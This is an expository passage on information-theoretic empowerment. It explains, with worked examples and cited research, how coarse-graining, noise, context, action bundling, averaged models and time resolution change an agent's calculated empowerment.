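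A small loss in the state somebody has chosen therefore gives little reassurance. State y loses nothing, but a person who checked only y would not know that the two descriptions disagree about x. One has to know the losses in all the states being compared.

### Adding detail to the report

The proof also works in reverse. Suppose the report already gives Y, and somebody adds a further detail D. Then

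I(Aⁿ; Y, D | s) = I(Aⁿ; Y | s) + I(Aⁿ; D | Y, s).

Adding the detail can't lower empowerment, and it raises the information conveyed only if it gives information about the actions beyond what Y gives. If, for each value of Y, the detail has the same probabilities whatever the agent did, it adds no information, whatever mixture of actions the agent uses, and empowerment stays the same.

Leaving out random static that an agent can't affect does not change its empowerment. For example, an agent might have two buttons, one that turns a screen's picture black and one that turns it white. Below the picture are two pixels of static, each on or off with equal probability whichever button the agent presses. If the description includes only the picture, empowerment is 1 bit. If it also includes the static, there are eight possible screens. Each button leads to four of them with probability ¼ each,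 and if the agent uses the buttons equally often, each screen has an overall probability of ⅛. The logarithm in the formula for mutual information is log₂ (¼ ÷ ⅛) = 1 for every screen that a button can produce, so empowerment is still 1 bit.

Empowerment would still be 1 bit with a million pixels of static, even though the number of possible screens would be astronomical, because the agent chooses the picture but doesn't control the static. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes only when the agent's actions determine the outcome, so applying that rule to the small screen would wrongly give 3 bits. If the agent could also choose the pattern of static, the two pixels would add 2 bits.

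Leaving out a detail can lower measured empowerment even if the agent cannot influence that detail. Suppose the screen has no static, but a fault inverts the picture at random half the time after the agent presses a button. A light in the corner of the screen shows whether the fault has occurred. Black and white are equally likely whichever button the agent pressed, so a report of the picture alone gives 0 bits. A report of the light alone also gives 0 bits, because the agent has no effect on it. A report of both reveals which button the agent pressed, and so gives 1 bit.

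The light is pure noise by itself and is useful only in combination with the picture. Geiger and Kubin similarly warn that in signal processing, even when an observation is a signal plus noise, the noise should not be equated with the irrelevant information. The test for adding a detail is therefore whether it is independent of the action given everything already in the report, since independence from the action alone is not enough.

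### Limited sensors and chosen outcomes

The same inequalities apply to an agent's sensors. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) note that early work on empowerment let the sensor show the entire state of the world, so it measured the agent's influence on the whole world instead of on what the agent perceives. A limited sensor can leave the agent uncertain about its starting state, and it can also hide part of the outcome of its actions. Only the second limitation matters here, since the starting state is fixed and known.

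A description of an outcome may be incomplete because the sensor is limited or because someone chose to leave part of its reading out of the calculation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but Salge and colleagues treat the second as a useful tool. For example, if the calculation includes only the location sensors, empowerment measures the agent's influence on where it will be.

They used this tool in their own experiments, in which an agent guided by empowerment moves around and rearranges a three-dimensional world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent uses the full state of the world to calculate its empowerment, but counts only the locations where it could end up. Moving a block therefore adds to its empowerment only if this changes where the agent can go. If the outcome had included the position of every block, each arrangement would have counted as a separate future,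 whether or not it helped the agent move around. The researchers report that, with the narrower outcome, the agent altered its surroundings in ways that suited its particular abilities and made the world more accessible to it.

Salge and colleagues also suggest that it is safe to ignore aspects of the world that the agent cannot influence. This is correct for their block world, where nothing happens by chance and the agent knows the starting state, so anything it cannot influence ends up the same whatever it does. In a noisy world, the advice can fail. No button affects the corner light on the faulty screen, but someone who left the light out for that reason would conclude that the agent had no control over the screen.

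A similar question arises when agents are penalized for each sensor they have. In earlier experiments that Salge and colleagues describe, simulated evolution selected agents for empowerment under such a penalty. Some sensors reliably disappeared, while others added enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty. The chain of terms above explains how this selection works, though not whether natural selection makes an agent's own sensors the right ones for defining its outcomes. A sensor's contribution is what it adds to the others, I(Aⁿ; D | Y, s), so its value depends on which sensors the agent already has. A sensor for the corner light would add a full bit if the agent could already see the picture, but nothing otherwise. If evolution added one sensor at a time, it could miss this pair, because neither sensor would outweigh its penalty until the other was in place.

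## Coarser knowledge of the present, coarser actions and averaged dynamics

A description can lose detail in places other than the outcome. An agent may know only roughly where it is, a designer may give it a few broad actions instead of many narrow ones, and a modeller may replace the rules for microstates with average rules for cells. Coarser actions can lower empowerment but not raise it, and the same is true on average of coarser knowledge of the starting state. Averaged rules can raise or lower the calculated value.

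### A door in the dark

Suppose a button opens a door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. A person who sees that the door is shut can press the button to open it or wait and leave it shut, so they have 1 bit of empowerment over the door's final position. Now suppose the person is in the dark and can't see the door, which is equally likely to be open or shut. The door ends up open half the time whether they press or wait, so they have 0 bits of empowerment.

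Engineers call this relationship XOR, for "exclusive or". If 1 stands for a press or an open door, and 0 for waiting or a shut door, the final position is 1 when exactly one of the action and the starting position is 1. Empowerment equals 1 bit minus the person's uncertainty about the starting position, so partial knowledge of that position restores part of the control. Someone who is 90% sure that the door is shut has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment.

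The general rule concerns an agent that knows only the cell k of its starting state. Each microstate x in the cell has its own channel from actions to outcomes, and the agent faces the average of these channels:

p(y | k, aⁿ) = Σ p(x | k) p(y | x, aⁿ), summed over the microstates x in k.

The capacity of the average channel is at most the average of the separate capacities:

Eₙ(k) ≤ Σ p(x | k) Eₙ(x).

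Mathematicians say that capacity is convex in the channel. To prove it, take the best mixture of action sequences for the average channel and imagine recording the starting microstate X next to the outcome. Extra detail in a record cannot lower the information it carries. The agent picked its actions without knowing X, so X by itself gives no information about them, and the enlarged record conveys the average of what the outcome would convey from each known start. From each start, that amount is at most the capacity. In symbols,

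I(Aⁿ; Y | k) ≤ I(Aⁿ; Y, X | k) = Σ p(x | k) I(Aⁿ; Y | x) ≤ Σ p(x | k) Eₙ(x).

Each inequality corresponds to a different way of losing information. The gap in the left inequality measures how much harder the outcome is to interpret when the starting state is unknown. The gap in the right one arises because the agent must use the same mixture of actions for every starting state, although the best mixture may differ between them.

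In the dark room, all of the loss comes from interpretation, because pressing half the time is the best mixture from either start. If a camera records both the door's starting and final positions, empowerment returns to 1 bit, just as it did when the report included the corner light on the faulty screen. But the person in the dark still can't choose whether the door ends up open. They can choose only whether it moves, which makes a difference to the outcome only because the camera also records the start. The recording adds no control for someone who cares only about the final position.

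The other loss appears if a person has three identical keys, only one of which fits a locked door, and must try one of them. A person who knows which key fits has 1 bit, because they can open the door or leave it locked. Without that knowledge they have 0 bits, because each key has the same one-in-three chance of opening the door. If the record of the outcome will show which key fits, but the person does not know when choosing, they do best to use the three keys equally often, which conveys 0.92 bits. With a hundred keys this falls to 0.08 bits, while a person who knows the right key in advance still has 1 bit. Knowledge can therefore be worth much less if it arrives after the choice.

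### Context-free and context-dependent empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues use the word context for whatever is taken as known about the start. It can be the full state of the world, the agent's current sensor reading, a memory of earlier readings, or any other variable that the coming actions do not affect. Context-dependent empowerment is the average of the capacities calculated separately for each value of the context, weighted by how often that value occurs. The agent knows the context before it acts, and the context also helps in interpreting the outcome. Context-free empowerment is the capacity of the single channel obtained by averaging over all starting states. In the keys example, context-dependent empowerment is 1 bit if the context includes which key fits, and context-free empowerment is 0 bits.

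In their survey, Salge and colleagues put the values in order:

context-free ≤ context-dependent ≤ average with the full state known.

Convexity gives both steps. The context-free calculation treats all starting states as one large cell, and splitting a cell can never lower the average.

Salge and colleagues use a grid as an extreme case in their paper on the block world. An agent on an endless grid can move up, down, left or right, and the outcome is its coordinates. If it knows where it starts, it has 2 bits of empowerment, because its four moves lead to four different squares, but if it has no idea where it starts, it has none. Strictly, no probability distribution gives every square of an endless grid the same chance. A finite grid whose opposite edges join up avoids this problem, and an agent that starts on a uniformly random square there has no empowerment because its position is still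 uniformly random after any move.

The result would be different if the outcome were the agent's displacement from where it started. Each move would then produce the same displacement from every square, and a different one from the other moves, so the agent would have 2 bits of empowerment even without knowing its location. How much empowerment the agent loses by not knowing where it started therefore depends on the description of the outcome.

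The ordering also holds only for averages. A specific state can have less empowerment than the context-free value, although Klyubin and colleagues write that it never does. Suppose the door is shut and its button opens it only if a hidden wire is intact, which it is half the time. A person has 1 bit if the wire is intact and 0 bits if it is cut, an average of 0.5 bits. Someone who doesn't know about the wire sees a button that works half the time. This is the same channel as the worn button, with a capacity of 0.32 bits. This context-free value is below the average, as it must be, but above the 0 bits of a person whose wire is cut.

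Context-free empowerment is of little use to an agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go, because it gives one number for all the states together and so cannot rank them. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, point out that such an agent has to distinguish between states of its environment. It works out which states each action might lead to, averages the empowerment of those states, and takes the action with the highest average.

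Salge and colleagues give a sufficient condition for merging starting states without losing empowerment: each action produces any given outcome with the same probability from all of those states. The average channel is then identical to the separate ones. For example, if the outcome is the door's position and the dust does not affect how the door moves, an agent that ignores the dust at the start loses no control over the door.

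An agent can sometimes ignore more of the present than the merging condition allows. Suppose the door has one button that opens it, one that shuts it, and one that does nothing. The result of the useless button depends on where the door starts, so the merging condition keeps the open and shut starts separate. But a person in the dark can use the other two buttons and still has 1 bit of empowerment. The survey by Salge and colleagues allows for such cases by defining the optimal context as the one with the lowest entropy among all contexts that reach the full-state value. For this door, the optimal context contains no information. There may be several optimal contexts, so this definition does not always give a single description of the present.

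A real agent must build its context from its own experience. At most, it can know its whole history of actions and sensor readings, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. Klyubin and colleagues therefore search for a machine with a limited number of internal states that updates its state after every action and reading. They look for the machine whose current state, used as the context, raises empowerment most above the context-free value. The agent can estimate both values from its own data, so it needs no outside observer to tell it which features of the world matter. The researchers tried the method on a Sony AIBO robot dog, in what the survey calls a basic proof of principle.

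### Bundles of actions

A designer can also simplify the channel's input. Suppose the designer replaces a robot's hundreds of motor commands with a few broad options, each of which picks a command at random with fixed probabilities. This cannot raise empowerment. Any way of choosing among the options is also a way of choosing among the original commands, and the outcome depends on the option only through the command. By the data-processing inequality, the outcome carries at most as much information about the option as about the command, and the information about the command cannot exceed the original capacity.

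The cost depends on which actions share a bundle. Take a switch with four positions, and let positions two and three light the same lamp:

| Options the agent has | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Each of the four positions | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| One; two or three by coin toss; four | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| One or two by coin toss; three or four by coin toss | 0.5 bits |
| One; four | 1 bit |

Bundling positions two and three does not reduce empowerment, because they have the same effect. Bundling one with two and three with four reduces it by more than one bit, because both bundles light the shared lamp half the time. An agent with only positions one and four has more empowerment than an agent with those two bundles, although it can never light the shared lamp. Both agents have two options, but the bundles' coin tosses add noise. When an agent can keep only a few options, it may therefore be better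 to choose one good representative from each group than to mix the group's members.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, develop such a procedure. They start from the idea that an organism or a game-playing program has limited resources for making decisions and cannot keep every possible plan in mind. Their "impoverished empowerment" is the capacity that remains when an agent may keep only a fixed number of action sequences. The procedure has three stages:

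1. Calculate ordinary empowerment and the mixture of sequences that achieves it.
2. Sort the sequences into the permitted number of groups with the information bottleneck method, which looks for groups that keep as much information as possible about the outcome while discarding other differences between the sequences.
3. From each group, keep the sequence that contributes most to the mutual information between sequences and outcomes.

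The researchers tried this on a grid with walls, where an agent could move in four directions but could not stay put. The agent had 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves but could keep only four, which limited its empowerment to at most 2 bits. On an open grid, the full set of sequences would reach 49 squares and give 5.61 bits, so cutting the number of sequences by a factor of about a thousand lowers empowerment by a little over 3.6 bits. The four sequences it kept usually spread out from the start in different directions, and very often one of them went through a doorway.

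Most of the sequences that stage 3 kept ended on squares that no other sequence reached. Stage 3 tends to keep such sequences because the best mixture gives them more weight than sequences that end on the same square as others. Whether this helps depends on what the agent needs, because a square that is hard to reach may also be a bad place to be.

A more basic problem was that the grouping ignored distance. With two moves, the agent has 16 sequences and can reach nine squares on an open grid. The method groups sequences that end on the same square, as it should. But if it has to form fewer than nine groups, it joins different squares arbitrarily and may put a square to the north with one to the south. Mutual information reflects only whether two outcomes differ, not how far apart they are, so merging distant squares loses no more of it than merging neighbours. Adding noise improved the groups,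 because an agent that is sometimes blown off course may end on the same square after either of two similar sequences.

Anthony and colleagues did not want to rely on noise, so they compared sequences by what the agent could do afterwards. For each sequence of n moves, they consider all possible continuations of m further moves, give each the same weight, and work out where the agent would be at the end:

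p(sₙ₊ₘ | aⁿ) = average of p(sₙ₊ₘ | aⁿ, aᵐ) over all continuations aᵐ.

Two action sequences belong together if the futures that can follow them overlap. The researchers call this overlap strategic affinity. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, presents it as a general way to sort sequences into strategies, even when the agent does not know its future task. The method needs a model of the world but no map of distances. On the grid, the agent can reach many of the same places from neighbouring squares, so the groups became compact regions.

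This comparison is itself a kind of bundling, because each sequence now stands for a fixed, uniform mixture of its continuations. The information that the sequence conveys about the final state therefore cannot exceed the empowerment at a horizon of n + m steps. It also cannot exceed the n-step empowerment, because random moves after step n can only obscure which state the agent had reached. The procedure loses some information about the outcome but helps tell which outcomes are alike.

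Another experiment used a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small space. A box blocked a doorway, the player had no goal, and the program could keep two of the 256 sequences of four moves. The researchers ran the program 1,000 times with three further moves after each sequence and 1,000 times with five. In the three-move runs, two kinds of ending made up 48.1% and 47.2% of the results. In the five-move runs, a single kind made up 92.7%. The world and the number of permitted sequences were the same in both cases, so the broad actions formed in this way depend on how far ahead the program looks when it compares sequences, and are not a fixed feature of the world.

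Anthony and colleagues also describe a much milder reduction that keeps one sequence for each reachable state. On the open grid, this would leave 49 of the 4,096 sequences and still give the full 5.61 bits. A program can repeat the reduction after every step and extend only the sequences it kept. In a deterministic world this loses nothing, because the agent's later options depend only on its current state. The work then grows with the number of states, which is usually far smaller than the number of sequences. In a noisy world, two sequences can reach the same states with different probabilities, and dropping one may lose information, so the researchers say that the reduction usually preserves full empowerment.

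### Averaged rules of motion

The world's true rules stay the same when an agent doesn't know its exact starting state or when its actions are bundled. To calculate empowerment over many steps, a modeller may simplify the rules as well by using an averaged macro-model. For each cell and action, this model gives the probability of moving to each cell next. The modeller calculates these probabilities by averaging over the microstates in the current cell, often with equal weights, and then applies the averaged rules repeatedly to predict several steps ahead.

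At each step, such a model treats the agent as if it were in a typical microstate of its cell. The agent's route may have led it to a particular microstate, and its own actions may have determined which one, but the model discards this information and averages over the cell's microstates again.

Suppose a traveller enters a railway station at s. Whatever they do, they arrive at platform p1, where every train goes to town u. At another platform, p2, travellers can choose between trains to u and v, but they cannot reach p2 from s. The description records only that a traveller is "on a platform", so p1 and p2 share a cell. The traveller's true two-step empowerment is 0 bits, because they always end up in u.

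The averaged model gives a different result because it puts the traveller on each platform half the time. If they try to go to u, they always get there. If they try to go to v, they succeed from p2 but end up in u from p1, so they reach v half the time. This channel has the same form as the worn button, and its capacity is 0.32 bits. The capacity is above zero only because the model gives half its weight to p2, the only platform where the traveller has a choice, even though they can never reach it.

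In a different version of the station, the traveller can walk to either platform, but all trains from p1 go to u and all trains from p2 go to v. The traveller chooses a town by choosing a platform, so their true empowerment is 1 bit. The model records only that they have reached "a platform". In the model, they then go to u or v with equal probability whatever they do, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

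| Station | True two-step empowerment | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Only p1 is reachable; p2 offers the choice of town | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| The choice of platform determines the town | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Neither error has a fixed upper limit. If the unreachable platform offers 16 towns, none of them served from p1, then in the averaged model the traveller reaches the chosen town half the time and u otherwise, so the model gives 2 bits when the true empowerment is 0. If the traveller can walk to any of 16 platforms, each with trains to its own town, the true empowerment is 4 bits and the model gives 0.

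Better weights help in only one of the two stations. In the station where p2 is unreachable, a modeller who gives all the weight to p1 gets the right answer for this entrance, though the same weights would fail for another entrance that leads to p2. In the station where the traveller chooses the platform, no fixed weights work, because the cell does not record the choice and the model therefore gives the same chances of reaching each town after either one.

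The overstatement is consistent with the theorem that a coarser report cannot raise empowerment, because that theorem applies to two reports of the same process. The averaged model describes a different process, in which travellers from this entrance are sometimes on p2.

### When the averaged model is exact

Both errors disappear if the partition is lumpable. This means that, for each action, all the microstates in a cell have the same chances of moving to each cell. In symbols, for every action a and every pair of cells C and D,

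Σ p(x′ | x, a), summed over the microstates x′ in D, is the same for every x in C.

The platforms fail this test in both stations. In the station where p2 is unreachable, the action "go to v" leads to u from p1 and to v from p2. In the station where the traveller chooses a platform, every action leads to u from p1 and to v from p2. A modeller who gives each platform its own cell gets the true values of 0 bits and 1 bit respectively. The description can still be coarse in other ways. If the traveller can catch the same trains from all twenty benches on a platform, the benches can share a cell.

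Under lumpability, every microstate in a cell has the same chances of moving to each cell under a given action, so averaging over the microstates does not change those chances. The model therefore gives the correct chances of being in each cell after the first action. It is also correct after the second, because the chances of reaching the next cell depend only on the current cell and the action, not on which microstate the traveller has reached or how they got there. The same argument applies to any number of steps. The model and the world then have the same channel from action sequences to final cells, and so the same capacity at every horizon.

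Even when the averaged model gives the correct empowerment over the cells, that value can be lower than the empowerment over the microstates. In the room with six microstates, suppose each of the person's six movements sets the door the same way regardless of how the dust lay before. The door-only partition is then lumpable, and the averaged model correctly gives 1 bit of control over the door, but the person has 2.58 bits of control over the door and dust together.

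Lumpability is also a stricter requirement than the condition for merging starting states, which concerns one horizon and one description of the outcome. Suppose each press of a remote control raises a blind by one notch, and its battery has enough charge for either one press or two. The outcome is the blind's height. With a horizon of one step, the charge makes no difference, and an agent has the full 1 bit of empowerment without knowing the charge. With two steps, the agent can reach two heights on the weaker battery and three on the stronger, which gives 1 and 1.58 bits. If both batteries are equally likely and the agent can't tell them apart, its empowerment is 1.17 bits, compared with an average of 1.29 if it could. A partition by height is not lumpable, because once the blind is up one notch, the effect of another press depends on the charge left.

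Exact lumpability is a demanding condition, but a nearly lumpable partition still limits the error. Suppose that, for every microstate and action, the model's probability that the next cell is in any given set of cells is off by at most one percentage point. Each step adds at most one point, so the corresponding error after n steps is at most n points. A partition that is good enough for a short horizon may therefore not be good enough for a long one.

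## The finest descriptions: resolution, noise and time

Modellers cannot avoid choosing a description by using the finest one available, even though a finer report of the outcome can never lower empowerment. If the outcome includes every trace that the agent's actions leave, all situations get the same value. If states vary continuously, the value can be infinite unless the modeller limits how small a difference can count, and the ranking of situations can depend on that limit.

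### When every action leaves a trace

All situations get the same value if the description and the world meet three conditions:

- The starting microstate includes whatever physically carries the agent's choice, such as the state of its brain or program. Two different action sequences therefore never begin from the same microstate.
- The dynamics are reversible, which means that two different microstates never turn into the same one. The laws of classical mechanics have this property.
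- The final microstate includes everything, including the agent itself and anything that has left the scene.

Someone who knew the final microstate could then, in principle, run the dynamics backwards to the starting microstate and read off the action sequence. No uncertainty about the sequence would remain, so

I(Aⁿ; X | s) = H(Aⁿ) − H(Aⁿ | X, s) = H(Aⁿ).

According to the saturation argument, if a description is fine enough that every action sequence leads to a different outcome, an agent with K possible sequences has log₂ K bits of empowerment in every situation. This is the most that K sequences can convey, and the agent reaches it by using them all equally often.

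The starting point s must include everything except the physical details that encode the agent's choice of action sequence. If s were the complete microstate, it would already determine which sequence the agent will perform, and empowerment would be zero everywhere.

The grid agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps. If only its final position counts, it has far more empowerment in the open than when walls seal it into a single square. But an agent that pushes against a wall still warms its motors and scuffs the paint, and the difference between the two situations disappears when the outcome includes such traces. The table gives the results when the traces are recorded as a tally of how often the agent used each action, and when they are recorded as the full order of its actions.

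| What the outcome includes | Agent in the open | Sealed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits | 0 bits |
| Final position and tally | log₂ 126 ≈ 6.98 bits | log₂ 126 ≈ 6.98 bits |
| Final position and full record | log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.61 bits | log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.61 bits |

If the description includes a tally of how often the agent took each action, the two agents have equal empowerment. Five steps can be divided among five actions in 126 ways. Position adds no further outcomes, because in the open the tally already determines it and in the sealed square it never changes. Both agents therefore have 126 possible outcomes, so empowerment values can become equal well before they reach the maximum.

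In their survey, Salge and colleagues conclude that a sensor that records every past action makes empowerment the same everywhere. A long horizon can have the same effect. With 100 steps, an agent in a maze of 100 squares can reach every square from any starting point, so every square has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and differences vanish when every state reaches the lower of these limits. The researchers call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

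Once empowerment saturates, its value depends only on how many action sequences the agent can perform. A fine enough description therefore reduces empowerment to the count of actions that Klyubin and colleagues had rejected as a measure of control.

### Leaving something out

The saturation argument fails if the final description omits part of the world. Suppose it leaves out the agent's own body, B, and keeps the rest of the world, W. Then

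I(Aⁿ; W | s) = I(Aⁿ; B, W | s) − I(Aⁿ; B | W, s).

The last term is the information about the actions that someone who already knew the rest of the world could still gain from the body. If a sealed agent's efforts have changed only its muscles, this term contains all the information about the actions, and the agent has 0 bits. But muscles warm the air, which warms the walls, so leaving out the body may only delay saturation until the traces have spread. It also requires deciding where the body ends, for example whether it includes clothes, tools and exhaled breath.

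Rules that merge different states can also prevent saturation. In the grid world, a step left followed by a step right leads to the same state as staying put twice, so you can't tell from the final state which of the two the agent did. Everyday processes can appear to merge states because the description leaves something out. Wiping a whiteboard leaves the same clean board whatever the writing was, but the ink is now on the cloth, and a description that included the cloth in enough detail would still distinguish the messages.

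The argument can also fail if the dynamics are truly random, because two action sequences may then lead to the same final microstate. Randomness does not always make it fail, however. The random static on the two-button screen did not hide which button the agent had pressed.

A model can also merge outcomes that would be distinct in reality. In the bicycle simulation that Jung and colleagues used, a bicycle that leans more than 12 degrees counts as fallen. From then on, every action leads to the same state, so empowerment is zero. A real rider on the ground can still turn the handlebars and scrape the road in many distinguishable ways. Empowerment is zero after the simulated fall only because the model omits these effects.

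### Continuous quantities

Empowerment can be infinite in a world of continuous quantities. Suppose an agent can set a slider to any position between 0 and 1, and a perfect sensor reads the position. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one setting can carry any amount of information. Salge and colleagues explain that such a channel has infinite capacity.

If the agent has only a finite list of actions, empowerment is finite but still uninformative. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with five possible actions and a horizon of three steps, which gives 125 sequences. Without noise, these sequences usually end in slightly different states, so nearly every starting state would have an empowerment of log₂ 125 ≈ 6.97 bits, whether the pendulum was hanging down or standing upright. The researchers added noise to avoid this.

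One way to limit precision is to divide the continuous range into cells of a fixed width and treat all states in a cell as the same. The edges of the cells can create false differences in empowerment. In an example by Salge and colleagues, an agent on a line moves 0.2 units at a time, and the description rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. The difference comes only from where the edges lie, since the line is the same everywhere. If the agent's real sensor rounded this way, the difference would be genuine, because the agent could perceive the effect of its move only near an edge.

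### A long line and a small square

Even without problems at the edges of cells, cell width can determine which of two situations has more empowerment. Suppose one agent can move to any point on a line of length 100, and another can move to any point in a square with sides of length 1. Both always arrive where they intend. With cells of width w, the line has 100/w cells and the square has 1/w² cells.

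| Cell width | Line of length 100 | 1-by-1 square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 9.97 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 0.01 | 13.29 bits | 13.29 bits |
| 0.001 | 16.61 bits | 19.93 bits |

Every tenfold reduction in cell width adds 3.32 bits of empowerment on the line and twice as much in the square, because the square has two dimensions to subdivide. The line's greater length adds a constant log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the two are equal at a width of 0.01, and the square has more empowerment at any smaller width. With small enough cells, the number of dimensions an agent controls matters more than how far it can move in any of them, so the square would eventually overtake even a line a million units long, though at a smaller cell width.

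The ranking changes only because the resolution does. Every description includes both agents' positions, whatever the cell width, unlike the descriptions that omitted the dust in the locked room. If the units are metres, the line could be a corridor and the square a tabletop on which someone can place a cup. The corridor offers more control with one-metre cells, but the tabletop offers more with one-millimetre cells. The definition of empowerment does not determine whether a difference of a millimetre matters.

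In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) state a theorem that, for any number of skills and any distance, however small, some continuous world has that many distinct skills whose outcomes all lie within that distance of one another. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit inside a tiny region, while the benefit of choosing among the outcomes becomes arbitrarily small, provided that rewards change gradually from place to place. For example, a square with sides of 0.001 has a million cells of width 0.000001, which again gives 19.93 bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the best and worst points in this square differ by less than 0.0015. The theorem does not show that such worlds are common, and it does not apply if a tiny difference has a large effect, as when a key must fit a lock.

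### Gaussian noise

Noise limits precision without sharp edges. In the simplest case, an agent chooses a number A, the world multiplies it by a gain g, and noise Z with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution blurs the result, so Y = gA + Z. Let N be the variance of the noise, and suppose that the average of A² cannot exceed a limit P, which engineers call the power. The agent's empowerment is then

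½ log₂ (1 + g²P/N).

The fraction compares the variation that the agent can cause with the variation due to noise. The limit on power is as necessary as the noise, because without a limit the agent could space its actions far enough apart to keep their results from overlapping, however strong the noise.

For actions and outcomes with several dimensions, Salge and colleagues describe an approximation that treats the effect of actions as linear. A change of coordinates then splits the problem into independent channels, each with its own gain gᵢ, and the capacities add up. With noise of the same variance N in every direction,

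Eₙ(s) ≈ max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + gᵢ²pᵢ/N), over all ways of dividing the power with Σ pᵢ ≤ P.

The best division of power starts with the channel that has the highest gain. Each added unit of power brings a smaller return there, and once the next unit would bring as much in another channel, both channels receive power. Engineers call this water-filling.

Noise has to affect every direction the agent can control. If a single direction is free of noise, the agent can put all its power there, and the capacity becomes infinite. Adding one perfectly precise reading to an otherwise noisy description therefore makes the result useless.

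Halving the noise's standard deviation, √N, reduces its variance to a quarter. If the agent's effect is initially ten times as large as the noise, this raises empowerment in one dimension from 3.33 to 4.32 bits. If the two are initially equal, empowerment rises from 0.5 to 1.16 bits, a gain of only 0.66. When noise is small, each halving adds about one bit per controllable dimension, just as halving the width of the cells added one bit on the line and two in the square.

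The amount of noise can also change how states rank by empowerment. Suppose that an agent controls one dimension with a gain of 10 in state x and two dimensions with a gain of 3 each in state y, and that P is 1. When the standard deviation of the noise is 1, x ranks higher, with an empowerment of 3.33 bits compared with 2.46 for y. When it is 0.1, y ranks higher, with 8.82 bits compared with 6.64 for x.

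In this formula, more power has the same effect as less noise. This helps to explain a result from Salge and colleagues, who simulated a pendulum whose controller always moved towards higher empowerment. With a weak motor, empowerment was low around the lower resting position, and the pendulum typically swung up and balanced. As the available power increased, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the lower position, and the controller left the pendulum hanging there. Almost all the empowerment comes from the direction with the highest gain until power is high enough for the other direction to matter as well. The researchers suggest that an agent with a strong motor does not need to leave the bottom because it can reach all the relevant positions from there.

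Unlike a more precise sensor, larger actions may take a real pendulum beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate, so reducing noise and increasing power are not equivalent in every respect.

### How researchers choose the noise

Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise to deterministic simulations. They used a variance of 0.01 for each variable of the pendulum and the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar, and 0.001 for the bicycle. For angles, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 5.7 and 1.8 degrees. They note that the noise can represent limited precision in either the agent's actions or its sensors.

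The same variance of 0.01 also applied to angular velocities. For the pendulum, this treats an uncertainty of 0.1 radians in the angle as comparable to one of 0.1 radians per second in the velocity. Measuring time in minutes but keeping the variance at 0.01 would change the description, because the uncertainty in velocity would be much smaller. Converting the noise along with the units would leave empowerment unchanged.

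Jung and colleagues say that they had no systematic way to set the noise, the horizon and the step length, which depend on one another, so they used trial and error for each task. They looked for the shortest horizon that would produce the desired behaviour. If the noise is too small compared with the typical distance between outcomes, empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, and if the noise is too large, the effects of different actions blur together.

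The controller received no goal, yet it swung up the pendulum and balanced it, kept the bicycle upright from many starting positions and brought the acrobot into a handstand. These results show that suitable settings exist for all three tasks. They are weaker evidence that empowerment can identify desirable states without human guidance, because the researchers knew what behaviour they wanted when they chose the settings.

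Later methods speed up the calculation but still require a choice of noise. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to estimate the gains from examples, and assume Gaussian noise of a standard size. Their method can also work from images, which another network first compresses into a short list of numbers. The noise then applies to these numbers, so its size has no fixed meaning in degrees or metres.

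*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the final observation, both to represent a realistic sensor and to keep the capacity finite. When several agents share a world, the method also counts the effects of the others' actions as noise. An agent's precision then depends partly on how strongly the others can disturb it, which follows from the model of the world and the agents' power limits. The user still has to supply the level of sensor noise.

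An empowerment value has a clearer meaning when the sensor error used to calculate it is measured. If a robot's sensor has an error of two degrees, the empowerment value based on that error describes what the robot can control and perceive. The value also reflects what the modeller wanted if they chose two degrees because it made the pendulum behave well.

### Steps and horizons

The modeller must also choose a resolution for time. Suppose a sealed agent chooses among five actions five times in a second, and the outcome includes a full record of its actions. Its empowerment is 11.61 bits. If the modeller divides the same second into 50 steps, with a choice at each step, its empowerment rises to 116.1 bits, although nothing about its situation has changed. If the outcome includes only the agent's position, its empowerment is 0 bits at either resolution.

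Short steps also make the calculation harder. Jung and colleagues therefore held each of the bicycle's actions constant for four simulation steps. Three actions then covered twelve steps, with 125 possible sequences instead of the 5¹² ≈ 244 million that a separate choice at each step would have allowed. Holding actions constant reduces the agent's options, particularly by ruling out rapid corrections, so for the same final moment it can lower empowerment but not raise it. A modeller can instead avoid steps altogether. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) calculates the capacity from a continuous control signal to the final state for linear systems, and relates the horizon to the available power.

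Salge and colleagues point out that longer steps extend the calculation further into the future but make the linear approximation less accurate. Their simulated pendulum balanced upright, swung back and forth or rested at the bottom, depending on the step length and power limit.

### Endpoints and trajectories

The modeller must also decide when to read the outcome. As in the switchboard example, counting the whole trajectory can give a higher value than counting only the endpoint. In the open, the grid agent's position after every step reveals each of its five moves, which gives 11.61 bits instead of 5.93. The sealed agent still has 0 bits because its position never changes. The two agents therefore still differ when the outcome includes every position along the way, but not when it includes every trace of their actions.

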